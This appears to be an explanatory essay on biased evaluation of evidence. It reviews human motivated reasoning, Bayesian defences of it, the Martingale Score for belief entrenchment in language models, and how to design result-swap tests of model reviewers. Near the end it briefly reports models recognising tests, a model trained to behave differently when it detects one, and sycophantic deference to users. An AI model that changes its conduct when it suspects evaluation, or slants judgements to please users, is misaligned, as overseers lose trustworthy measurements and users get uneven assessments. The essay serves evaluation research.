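Sometimes a reader can fairly object to a visible feature in one version and not in the other. The clearest case is statistical power, the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists. With 400 students in two equal groups and the usual 0.05 threshold, a study has about an 85% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). For a difference of 0.2, the chance is only about 52%.

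If such a study finds no significant difference, a reviewer can reasonably object that 400 students are too few to rule out a small effect. If it finds a clear difference, that objection mostly no longer applies, because the study detected one, though low power is still a reason to suspect that the estimate is too large. But when two versions of the study report equal and opposite differences, the objection can't be fair to only one of them.

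This complicates Emerson's experiment with orthopaedic reviewers, because those who read the no-difference version may also have had reason to ask whether the study had enough statistical power. That could explain some of the difference in methods scores between the two groups, but it doesn't explain why reviewers of the positive version missed more of the planted errors.

Confounding can also give reason to doubt one result but not its opposite. If the psychologist had let students choose their format and the keener ones had chosen paper, their keenness could explain why the paper group did better. If the screen group had done better despite being less keen, that result would be more impressive.

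A reader can check an objection by asking whether they could have written it down before seeing the result. "This sample can't rule out a small difference" and "letting students choose will favour paper" pass this test, but "four hundred is too few if screens win" fails because it depends on the result.

### Counting the prior twice

In the worked example, a study favours screens 78% of the time if screens are at least as good and 22% of the time if paper is better. The result is therefore about 3.5 times as likely in the first case, and this ratio determines how far the reader should update. The ratio already allows for the 30% chance that the study is unsound, and it doesn't depend on the reader's prior about paper. Two readers who trusted the study equally beforehand but had opposite priors about paper should therefore give its result the same weight, even though they should now disagree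 about whether the study is sound.

A reader can easily make the mistake of using the prior to discount the same result twice. If the reader lowers the study's quality from 0.70 to 0.46 after seeing that screens won, and then uses 0.46 to decide how much the result should count, the ratio drops from 3.5 to about 2.2. Confidence in paper then falls from 90% to only 81%, when it should have fallen to 72%.

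The error grows when the evidence is mixed. Suppose the reader starts at 90% and sees two independent studies of this kind, one for each side. The correct calculation leaves the reader at 90%. A reader who counts the prior twice gives too much weight to the study they agree with and too little to the other, and ends up at about 95%. Someone who started at 10% ends up at about 5% by the same mistake, so both become more certain even though the evidence was balanced.

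Lord and colleagues made a similar charge against the students in their death penalty experiment. MacCoun quotes them as saying that the students' main failing was their "readiness to use evidence to bolster the very theory or belief" that had justified reading the evidence in a biased way, rather than the biased reading itself.

Automated literature reviews could easily make the same mistake. If one model scores each study's quality after seeing its result, and another uses those scores as weights and then adds its own view of what is plausible, the prior is counted twice, even though neither model does anything odd.

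### Is the human double standard irrational?

Koehler, who ran some of the best-known experiments on this bias in scientists, also defended it. A study that agrees with well-founded beliefs is more likely to be a good one, so a scientist may rate it more highly. In MacCoun's summary, the final judgement is defensible so long as people assess the strength of the evidence soundly and combine it consistently with their priors. In a 1999 review, the political scientists Gerber and Green reached a related conclusion, using a formal model of both Bayesian and biased learners to find conditions under which biased assimilation is consistent with Bayes' rule. They also criticised experiments that hadn't controlled for what participants already knew.

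Hahn and Harris (2014) reject the "neutral evidence principle", which holds that evidence should have the same strength for everyone, regardless of their prior beliefs. Most people know about research only from reports, and a surprising report is a reason to trust its source less. Readers who already differ in how much they trust a source needn't agree on the strength of its next report. Hahn and Harris describe a computer simulation by Olsson in which Bayesian agents learn from the world and from one another, judging each other's reliability by what they hear. Some agents end up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagrees, but most arrive at the truth. Hahn and Harris call a habit of judgement a bias only if it leads to errors on average across many situations and an available alternative would do better.

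That standard is sensible, but one of their reassurances is weaker. They suggest that polarisation in the death penalty study may have improved average accuracy, since one camp must have moved towards the truth. Elsewhere they describe a common way of scoring forecasts that penalises the square of the error. On that measure, if two equal camps move from 90% and 10% to 95% and 5%, the average penalty rises from 0.41 to about 0.45, whichever camp is right.

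Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* that people with opposite priors can correctly move further apart after seeing the same data. This can happen when they hold different beliefs about another factor that affects what the data mean. In their example, two doctors see the same high cholesterol result, which suggests one disease if the patient has low blood sugar and another if the patient has high blood sugar. If the doctors expect different blood sugar levels, they will draw opposite conclusions.

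They apply this to the death penalty study by assuming that participants think most researchers disagree with them, and that participants expect researchers to find what they already believe. A supporter of the death penalty would then learn little from a study that found no deterrence, because biased researchers would have reported that anyway. A study that found deterrence despite the researchers' leanings would be much more informative. Opponents would reason the same way in reverse, and both camps would become more confident in their views.

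This shows that rational polarisation is possible, but it may not be what happened. According to MacCoun, both groups of students believed that the existing evidence favoured their side, so they seem unlikely to have expected most researchers to disagree with them.

MacCoun adds a defence based on standards of proof rather than priors. How sure someone should be before accepting a claim depends on which mistake would be worse. In the simple rule he gives, the required probability is the harm of wrongly accepting the claim divided by the combined harm of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting it. If a school thinks that scrapping good textbooks would be four times as bad as keeping poor ones, it should scrap them only when it is at least 80% sure they are poor. But MacCoun points out that this justifies making different decisions, not judging the same evidence to be stronger or weaker, which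 is where he thinks much of the bias in the experiments arises.

*Believe What You Will* (Jettinghoff, 2025) tests the Bayesian defence in another way. If people were only being careful with claims that contradict what they know, they might be hard on good evidence for the other side, but they would have little reason to go easy on bad evidence for their own. In four studies, Jettinghoff found that people were also willing to treat anecdotes and the opinion of a single non-expert as evidence when these favoured what they wanted to believe. A Bayesian would also give a welcome report somewhat more credit, as the rise from 0.70 to 0.79 shows, but that credit is for quality the reader can't see directly. It doesn't explain going easy on an anecdote, because the weakness of an anecdote is easy to see.

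People who defend doubting a study because its result is surprising have shown that a gap in overall ratings proves little unless someone also measures what the raters already believed. They haven't explained why one supporter of the death penalty thought a study's choice of states was careful and another thought the same choice was flawed, when both could see the choice and only the result differed.

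Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that would distinguish rational updating from motivated reasoning. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* sets out a model and an experimental design for doing so. *Bayesian or biased?* compares what people believe after seeing evidence with what an unbiased Bayesian would believe. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking tended to end up closer to the Bayesian answer, which is further evidence against the idea that clever people are more biased.

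Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order of information to test for motivated reasoning. A Bayesian who receives the same facts in a different order should finish with the same beliefs. But if one fact creates a motive, such as which party endorses a ballot proposition, the order may matter, because that motive can bias only how people interpret the facts that come after it. A tester could similarly tell a model what the user sells before or after it reads the study. An order effect would be weaker evidence of motive in a model than in a person, because language models are generally sensitive to how their instructions are arranged.

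### The Martingale Score

A Bayesian can't expect a new study to make them more confident on average. In the worked example, the reader is 90% sure of paper. They think there is a 0.724 probability that paper will win, which would raise their confidence to 97%, and a 0.276 probability that screens will win, which would lower it to 72%. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is exactly 90%. If the reader could predict that the next study would leave them more confident, they should be more confident already. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

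He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a test for language models. They record a probability when the model starts reasoning (b_prior) and another later on, take the change (Δb), and fit a straight line through many questions:

Δb = β₁ × b_prior + β₀ + ε

Here β₀ is a constant, ε is whatever the line doesn't explain, and the slope, β₁, is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian, the expected change is zero at every starting probability, so the slope is zero. A positive slope means that high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so the model moves further toward the answer it first favored. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

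The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question. The first kind was forecasting questions from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second was contested opinions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In the third, the model acted as the senior academic who decides whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, based on its abstract, the reviews and the replies to them.

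When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for decisions about papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. A slope of 0.086 means that the gap between a paper starting at 90% and one starting at 10% grows by about 7 percentage points with each step of reasoning. Telling the models to be critical of their own opinions made almost no difference overall (0.072, against 0.075 without the instruction).

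He and colleagues also had copies of a model debate each other, and concluded that debate reduces entrenchment overall. But for decisions about papers, the slope was higher with debate than with step-by-step reasoning in 13 of 18 comparisons.

A positive slope can come from caution as well as stubbornness. A Bayesian expects a slope of zero by their own estimates, but the slope across real questions will be zero only if those estimates are well calibrated, so that claims given 70% turn out to be true 70% of the time. A model that cautiously starts at 60% when 80% would be right will tend to move further above 50% as it thinks, which makes its estimate more accurate. He and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation for forecasts, where scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions. They didn't establish the same link for decisions about papers, possibly because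 acceptance is a noisy measure of quality.

The measure of belief is a bigger problem. Language models report their own confidence unreliably, so a separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of other models and of two people, although the people rated only about 20 problems each. But the judge was instructed to estimate, as an independent observer, how likely it thought the answer was. The score may therefore measure how much a one-sided argument shifts the judge's own estimate rather than how confident the other model is.

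The negative slopes in step-by-step reasoning add to this worry. All three occurred when the model was making decisions about papers and the experimenters had told it to argue only for its existing belief, an instruction that should have produced the strongest entrenchment.

The score concerns a model's own starting view, and the tests include no user for the model to please. In a few tests by He and colleagues, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 for being sycophantic scored 0.070 on contested opinions. The version that followed scored 0.067, though the instructions differed somewhat.

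## How to test a model by swapping a study's result

The score from He and colleagues tracks a model's confidence as it reasons, so it can't show whether the model judges a study's methods more strictly when the result is unwelcome. A swap test measures this directly, but a careless test can easily indicate a bias that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

### Building the test

The tester first chooses claims on which the model has a clear prior, including some it rates as likely true ("Regular drinking causes throat cancer") and some it rates as likely false ("COVID-19 vaccination causes throat cancer"). It also helps to include a few claims that the model puts near 50%. The model's prior doesn't favor either result on those claims, so a large gap would suggest that something is wrong with the test.

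The tester should measure the prior in separate sessions, because a model that has just said vaccines don't cause cancer may grade the next study to stay consistent with its answer. The wording of the question also matters. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, asked models which of two claims was more likely. Yang paired three claims in every combination and showed each of the three pairs in both orders, with nine wordings of the question and three wordings of the claims, for a total of 162 comparisons per topic. These comparisons give a dependable ranking but not a probability, which a tester needs to work out how much doubt is fair. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for percentages, and also asked how many times out of ten they would call a statement true. A careful tester would probably use both comparisons and percentages.

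Next, the tester writes two versions of an invented study, keeping everything the same except the result. In this example, researchers follow the health records of two million adults for six years, adjust for age, smoking and earlier illness, and choose the end date before looking at any data. In one version, throat cancer is 80% more common in the exposed group, while in the other the rates are the same and the margin of error is narrow enough to rule out an increase close to that size. Without the narrow margin, a reviewer could fairly object that the study was too small to detect an increase.

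A neutral version shows how the model judges the methods when its expectations about the result can't influence it. To make one, the tester can leave the results out, as Mahoney did for one group of reviewers, or keep them and call the exposure "X".

The model then rates the design, the sample size, the stopping rule and the credibility of the result. Credibility may fairly differ between the versions, but the other ratings shouldn't. If the model gives all the ratings at once, one can affect another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it rates at the same time, even though the text stays the same. People show a similar halo effect, in which one impression affects every rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares 12 models with human markers on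 two sets of essays, and no model had a larger halo effect than the more susceptible human. The problem is more serious in a swap test than in essay marking, because fair doubt about credibility could unfairly lower the rating for sample size. Asking for each rating in a separate session avoids this.

Each version of the study also needs a fresh session, because earlier verdicts can influence later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models make yes-or-no judgements about computer code, online comments and meals, either alone or after a run of earlier verdicts that were mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average, and five had as much effect as fifty. The shift was about twice as large on items the model was already unsure about, and models are presumably unsure about many judgements of research methods.

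### Four versions of one study

Suppose the model's prior is that alcohol causes throat cancer and the vaccine doesn't. Its average ratings of the design, on an invented ten-point scale, are:

| | Study finds harm | Study finds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Vaccine | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The model's ratings average 7.25 for the results that fit its prior ("alcohol harms" and "vaccine harmless") and 5.75 for the results that contradict it ("alcohol harmless" and "vaccine harms"). The model therefore rates the same design 1.5 points higher, on average, when the result fits its prior.

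A tester who used only the alcohol studies would also have found a gap of 1.5 points, but couldn't have ruled out that the model simply prefers studies that find an effect, as Emerson's reviewers did. Across both topics, "harm found" and "no harm found" each average 6.5, so a general preference for positive findings can't explain the gap. The model rates the alcohol studies half a point higher overall (6.75 against 6.25), but this doesn't affect the gap because each topic has one congenial and one uncongenial result.

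As a formula, with each letter standing for an average rating:

Gap = ½ × [(alcohol harms − alcohol harmless) − (vaccine harms − vaccine harmless)]

In this example, the gap is ½ × [1.5 − (−1.5)] = 1.5. A model that rated positive findings higher regardless of topic might give 7.5 and 6.0 for alcohol, and 7.0 and 5.5 for the vaccine. Its gap would be ½ × (1.5 − 1.5), or zero. The subtraction also removes the effect of any fair objection that applies equally to every study that finds nothing.

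Alcohol causes throat cancer, but knowing that doesn't justify marking down a design that the model praised when the result was reversed.

The neutral version, which omits the results, shows where the gap comes from. If the model rates its methods 7.2, the same as when it agrees with the conclusion, it is marking down studies it disagrees with. If it rates them 5.8, the same as when it disagrees, it is marking up studies it agrees with. Mahoney's reviewers seem to have done both, since those who saw no results gave ratings in between.

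### Telling a gap from ordinary variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different ratings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a single run agreed with the majority verdict of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs. Stability also depends on what the model has to judge. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent model on one set of chatbot answers gave the same judgement in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

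Average scores vary much less between runs than individual results do. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that repeating an unchanged evaluation altered 21.2% of the individual outcomes but moved the total score by only about a point. So if a model reviews each version once and the reviews differ, that is weak evidence of a double standard, because the model might have produced the same contrast by reviewing one version twice. The tester should check this by running each version again unchanged.

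More runs don't make up for having too few studies. Fifty runs can measure the gap for the throat cancer study very precisely, but that study may have a quirk that matters more for one result than the other. It's better to write many studies, calculate a gap for each and treat those gaps as the data. Suppose 40 studies have an average gap of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 2. The standard error is 2 ÷ √40, or about 0.32, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 2.1 points. Treating 40 studies with ten runs each as 400 independent observations would make the interval far too narrow.

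The gap should also be larger for claims on which the model has a stronger prior. If the gap is as large for claims the model rated 55% likely as for those it rated 99% likely, the prior is probably not the cause.

### What to swap

Reversing the result is the most direct test of a double standard, because the topic and methods stay the same. It works best when equal and opposite results are both believable, as with paper and screens. Few readers would believe that drinking nearly halves the risk of throat cancer, so that example has to compare a finding of harm with a finding of no harm. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a project that turned trial results into 6,962 matched pairs of true and false claims. "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron" has an obvious opposite, but a finding of no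 effect doesn't, so the researchers marked claims from trials that found no effect as uncertain.

Relabelling the exposure keeps every number the same and changes only what the numbers are about. Yang does this with datasets about alcohol, a vaccine and an unnamed exposure. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) renames the treatments in reports of real medical trials.

Relabelling a study can change which objections to it are fair. Drinkers are more likely to smoke, and smoking also causes throat cancer, so a critic may wonder whether the researchers adjusted for it well enough. People who choose vaccination may look after their health in other ways, which could hide a harm from the vaccine. Both objections count against the results that the model expects. A fair critic might therefore rate the versions with those results slightly lower, and the measured gap would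 understate the model's bias. With other topics, the gap could overstate it.

A fictional topic avoids most of this because the model has no prior about it. Mo and colleagues used made-up words such as "blirbex" and checked that they weren't in a dictionary or in Wikipedia's medical articles. A tester can also create a prior of roughly known strength by giving the model invented background evidence before the study, much as Koehler did with his students. But a belief the model acquired a few paragraphs earlier may not behave like one from pretraining, so a small gap on fictional topics wouldn't rule out a large one on real topics.

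None of these versions shows which rating is wrong. The throat cancer design may deserve 7.25, which would make the model too harsh on uncongenial results, or 5.75, which would make it too lenient on congenial ones. If the model is acting as an analyst, the tester can find out by generating synthetic data with a known effect and checking which label leads the model away from the correct answer. The tester needs one dataset with a real effect and another without, because a model that always reported an effect of alcohol would look accurate if every dataset contained one.

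A planted flaw serves a similar purpose in testing a reviewer, as it did in Emerson's experiment. The flaw must be equally serious whichever way the result goes. *ReviewerGPT?* (2023) contains an early example for language models, a pair of abstracts about whether coffee changes how fast people walk. Both report a p-value of 0.35, but one concludes that the test "failed to reject" the hypothesis of no effect, and the other wrongly concludes that the test "accepts" it.

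The tester also needs versions without the flaw, because reporting the flaw more often doesn't by itself show that a model is better at detecting it. Suppose a model reports the flaw in 70% of flawed papers with uncongenial results and in 45% of those with congenial results. If it also reports the flaw in 30% of *sound* papers with uncongenial results and 5% of sound papers with congenial ones, the difference between flawed and sound papers is 40 points in both cases. The model is then no better at detecting the flaw when the result is uncongenial, but reports it more often whether or not it is present.

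### Adding the user's belief

So far, the only belief in the test has been the model's own. To measure sycophancy as well, the tester adds a sentence about what the user believes and varies it independently of the topic and the result. In half of the sessions, the user says they expect the exposure to be harmful, and in the other half that they expect it to be harmless. If the user's agreement raises each rating in the earlier table by 0.4 points and disagreement lowers it by 0.4, the ratings become:

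| | User expects harm | User expects no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol, harm found | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Alcohol, no harm found | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Vaccine, harm found | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Vaccine, no harm found | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Results that fit the model's prior still average 7.25, and those that contradict it still average 5.75. Results that fit the user's belief average 6.9, and those that contradict it average 6.1. So the model's prior accounts for a gap of 1.5 points and the user's belief for a gap of 0.8.

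Statisticians call this a crossed design, because every version of one factor appears with every version of the other. Without it, the tester couldn't separate the effect of the model's prior from the effect of the user's view. If every user shared the model's prior, the gap between expected and unexpected results would be 2.3 points, and the tester might attribute all of it to the prior. The gap would be only 0.7 if every user disagreed with the model. In practice, the two effects may not simply add together. For example, a model might defer to the user only on claims where its prior is weak, which the tester can check by comparing the user's effect across claims.

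The user's belief might also be evidence, so Atwell and colleagues tried to separate evidence from flattery with three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained nobody's opinion. In the second, an unnamed person predicted an outcome, and in the third, the user made the same prediction. Any further shift in the model's answer between the second and third conditions comes from whose opinion it is. Since quoting only one outside opinion may hint that the user agrees with it, this comparison could underestimate sycophancy.

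*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that how much weight a model should give a user's confidence or claimed expertise depends on the model's role and what is at stake. That makes sycophancy hard to define for many questions, but the user's opinion still shouldn't change how a model rates something it can see in the study, such as the sample size.

The tester should put a wish, such as "I'm hoping to show that alcohol is harmless", in a separate version of the prompt from a belief, such as "I think alcohol is harmless", because a wish isn't evidence. The form of the sentence can also affect the model's answer. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points between prompts phrased as questions and prompts phrased in other ways. The tester should therefore use several phrasings,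 and the same ones for both beliefs.

### When the edit changes more than the result

Changing a study's result always changes some words too, and language models react to wording. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the gender of the patient in medical exam questions, and a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead reworded a sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias.

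They describe every such edit as a compound treatment, meaning that it combines the change the tester intended with any others the new wording introduces. They address this by comparing the edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. The share matters because longer edits cause more changes in the model's answers. On one medical question, the model changed its answer 6% of the time when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text, and 14% of the time when it altered 60%.

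A swap test needs to compare the edit's effect with both the variation between repeated runs of the unchanged prompt and the effect of a paraphrase. The paraphrase comparison can overturn published findings. When Yang and colleagues used it to reanalyse an experiment on whether a patient's gender and writing style influenced medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. All five concerned one smaller model's reaction to colourful language, such as added exclamations. Repeating the unchanged prompt alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than run-to-run variation, but 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with a paraphrase.

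The direction of the changes also helps to distinguish bias from random sensitivity to wording, which should raise some ratings and lower others without favouring the results that the model expects. Yang and colleagues showed the value of checking direction using short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the gender to female made the models consistently lean more towards "nurse", although in the larger model it changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did. A tester who recorded only whether a model accepted or rejected a paper could easily miss a bias that a finer scale would detect.

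Some wording effects push judgments in a consistent direction, though, and these are more dangerous. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that language model reviewers preferred papers rewritten in confident language, often enough to change whether they would accept them. In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), models overrated the rigour of medical studies whose abstracts contained spin, or overly favourable presentation of the treatment's results, and were slightly more susceptible to it than human experts. If "harm found" comes with "clearly demonstrates" and "no harm found" comes with "failed to detect", the tone alone could produce a gap. The four-version design removes this problem only if the tone is the same for both topics. The simplest remedy is to write every result with the same sentence structure and degree of confidence.

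It also helps to include changes with predictable effects. Cutting the two million records to two hundred should lower the sample-size rating, while moving the study to a similar city shouldn't. If the model doesn't react to the smaller sample, then finding no gap between its ratings for the two results is weak evidence that the conclusion doesn't affect its judgment. Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran a similar check in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, where they planted flaws in machine learning papers. They built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw and used it to show that their statistics would detect a real reaction.

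Paraphrases are an imperfect baseline. If some of them subtly change the meaning, the model has good reason to judge the methods differently, so the baseline will be too high and could hide a real bias. A gap no larger than the effect of a paraphrase is therefore inconclusive, especially in a small test.

### Contradictions left by the edit

If the tester changes the result to "alcohol is harmless" but the discussion section still explains how alcohol damages the throat, a reviewer would be right to call the paper incoherent. Relabelling can leave similar inconsistencies, such as a vaccine study that records "drinks per day".

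Automated editing makes such mistakes likely, so people need to check the edits. Dycke and Gurevych used a language model to insert their flaws and asked three researchers to inspect a sample. The researchers found 91.3% of the edits plausible but only 79.4% minimal, so about one in five changed more than it should have. Mo and colleagues had a model replace every mention of a treatment, then inspected 50 examples of each kind of replacement. In a swap test, the tester can avoid many of these mistakes by generating the text and tables from one template and leaving out any discussion of why the result occurred. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test can then check every version for contradictions.

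### Famous studies

A model may also have learned a well-known paper's real finding in training, in which case it would be right to object when the tester reverses the result. Famous psychology experiments cause a different problem, because the training data probably describes how people behaved in them.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this with Asch's conformity experiment. In that experiment, people hear several others give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third then go along with the group. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt named the experiment, it went along 83.3% of the time, sometimes after stating the correct length. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate under the named prompt fell to 39.2%. Two Llama models almost never conformed under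 either prompt.

If a tester uses the 1979 death penalty materials, the test might measure how well the model knows the experiment by Lord and colleagues instead of how it judges methods. New studies are safer because the model is less likely to know them. Before using one, the tester can show the model only the methods section in a separate session and ask whether it recognises the study.

### Order, suspicion and giving the purpose away

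A model might also judge the methods differently if it reads the result first rather than last, so the tester should use the same order in every version or use both orders equally often. If a session asks for several ratings, the tester can shuffle them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes shuffling both the items and the rating criteria in each of 9,000 runs.

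Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Given a random test and a random real conversation, the weakest models would give the test the higher suspicion score about 76% of the time and the best model about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. A question that brought out this ability in one model could work little better than chance on another, so a tester shouldn't rely on a single question.

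It's less clear how much suspicion changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. In a swap test, suspicion alone shouldn't create a gap between the two grades, because both versions look equally artificial. The greater risk is that a model guesses the test's purpose and grades more evenly than it would for a real user.

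Realistic papers and ordinary requests reduce this risk. The tester can also show the finished transcripts to fresh copies of the model, ask whether each looks like a test, and compare the gap in the transcripts that look most like tests with the gap in those that look least like tests.

The prompt shouldn't reveal the purpose of the test. An instruction such as "Apply equal standards whatever the result" reveals it, as does showing the model both versions in the same session. The instruction may still be useful in a separate set of sessions, where the tester can compare the gap with and without it. Even if the instruction removes the gap, users who don't include it will still get uneven grading.

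## How models read evidence that contradicts what they believe

Few researchers have run a full swap test on language models. Most have asked a model to state what a study found, work out what some numbers show, or say whether a claim is true. A model's prior beliefs can affect its answers on one of these tasks without affecting the others. This is a large part of why some researchers report that models keep their beliefs despite contrary evidence, while others report that models accept almost anything they read.

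### Stating what a study found

In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues reversed the main result in the abstracts of 250 real cancer trials, so that a trial that had met its main goal was now reported as failing, and vice versa. Three models then classified each trial with one word, "positive" or "negative". In other runs, the models saw only a trial's title or only its DOI, the code that identifies a paper online.

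| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Edited abstract | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Edited abstract with the original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

An answer about an edited abstract counted as correct if it matched the edited result. About 58% of the original trials were positive, so the models' scores when given only the DOI suggest that they had learned a little about the real papers or the journals that published them. But when an abstract contradicted the real result, the models nearly always followed the abstract. Adding the DOI lowered Gemini's and Claude's scores by about one percentage point each, or two or three answers out of 250.

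Most of Claude's errors were on failed trials that the researchers had rewritten as successes. It labelled 92% of these correctly, and 90% when it also saw the DOI. The errors could reflect prior knowledge of the trials, or they could come from the editing. The researchers left secondary outcomes unchanged where they could, so some of the rewritten trials may have read as mixed results.

A one-word answer about the main result doesn't show how a model would rate the trial. But the materials would work well for testing this, because the edits changed the methods section in only 4 of the 250 abstracts. A swap test would need little more preparation: the same models could be asked to rate the methods in both versions, although they might recognise some of the trials.

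In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short lists of facts on Czech and Slovak topics and asked them to turn each list into sentences. Some lists were true, some contained a wrong name, place or date, and some described invented people and places. Another model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reproduced the list. Texts based on false lists scored only 0.05 points lower than texts based on true ones.

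Even that small difference may come from the judge, Kimi K3. On a sample that people also scored, its scores were 0.35 points higher than theirs when the list was true, but only 0.16 points higher when it was false. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge instead, the penalty for false lists was 0.18 points, more than three times as large. Any swap test in which one model grades another's answers runs the same risk, because the grader's own priors can affect its scores.

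A model can only disbelieve a statement if it knows better. The largest models correctly sorted the lists into true, false and invented just over half the time, and the smallest did little better than the one in three expected from guessing. Kochelka and colleagues therefore also grouped the scores by how each model had judged the list. For the large models, scores were almost the same for lists they took to be true (4.94) and lists they took to be false (4.92). Among the exceptions was Llama 4 Scout's response to a list that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. It wrote 1620, which is the correct year but not what the task asked for.

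### Too little doubt

Users want a summary to follow the text, but this is less welcome when the text is absurd. Mo and colleagues replaced the treatments in medical trials with made-up words such as "blirbex", and also with unsuitable medicines, everyday objects and poisons. They put 203 clinical questions to nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each question, the models could answer that an outcome with the treatment was higher than, lower than or the same as with the comparison, or they could answer "uncertain".

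Without trials to read, the models chose "uncertain" more often for the strange treatments than for the real ones. When given the doctored trials, they answered much as they had for the real treatments. Telling a model to act as an experienced clinician made no difference. Telling it to be sceptical helped a little, but the substitutions still raised the rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model.

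When models were given the trials, their written reasoning about poisons showed no sign that anything was wrong in up to 80% of responses. Sometimes a model seemed to notice a problem but then explained it away. For example, when the treatment was a SIM card, one model suggested that the term might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material.

The models should have doubted results this implausible far more than they did. A reader should lose most of their trust in a report claiming that a toxic dose of cocaine improved HIV treatment. One of the rare responses that showed this much doubt noted that nobody would use cocaine in such a treatment and questioned whether the article was reliable.

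Mo and colleagues looked for a possible explanation inside one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from ordinary objects using the model's internal numbers, then applied it to each mention of "toaster" in a doctored trial. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labelled the toaster a treatment. It didn't fully switch when random medical sentences mentioned a toaster just as often. This result covers one word in one model, but it fits the idea that the surrounding evidence overwrites what the model knew.

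The wording of the questions may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A typical question began "Given these studies", so a model that answered "higher" may only have been reporting what the studies found. People face the same ambiguity when a researcher asks them what a table shows about gun laws. Still, a patient who asks about a treatment and gets a confident answer with no warning is unlikely to consider whether the model is reporting the studies' findings or endorsing them.

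A model that accepts every study doesn't have a double standard, and a test that reverses a study's conclusion would correctly find no difference in how the model judges the methods. It is still a poor reader, because it repeats the findings of bad studies whichever side they favour.

### When the task calls for the model's own knowledge

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, tested whether the task determines how much a model's prior belief interferes. They asked a model the same question in several ways, and counted an answer as its belief only if the model gave that answer every time and rejected the alternative. Then they showed the model passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly, and varied what the model had to do with them.

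Contradictions had almost no effect on copying a sentence out of the passage, but when GPT-5.2 had to answer a question from the passage alone, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage absurdly contradicted its belief than if the passage agreed. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from its own knowledge, it was right 89.2% of the time with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one. So telling the model to use one source didn't stop the other from influencing its answers. The cancer trials and the Czech fact lists were close to the copying task, which probably explains why prior beliefs mattered so little there.

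A model's response also depends on whether it has already answered the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions and added a sentence with a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the false answer 99.1% of the time when the sentence came before the question, and 85.1% of the time when the conversation already contained the model's own answer. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98.4% to 84.0%.

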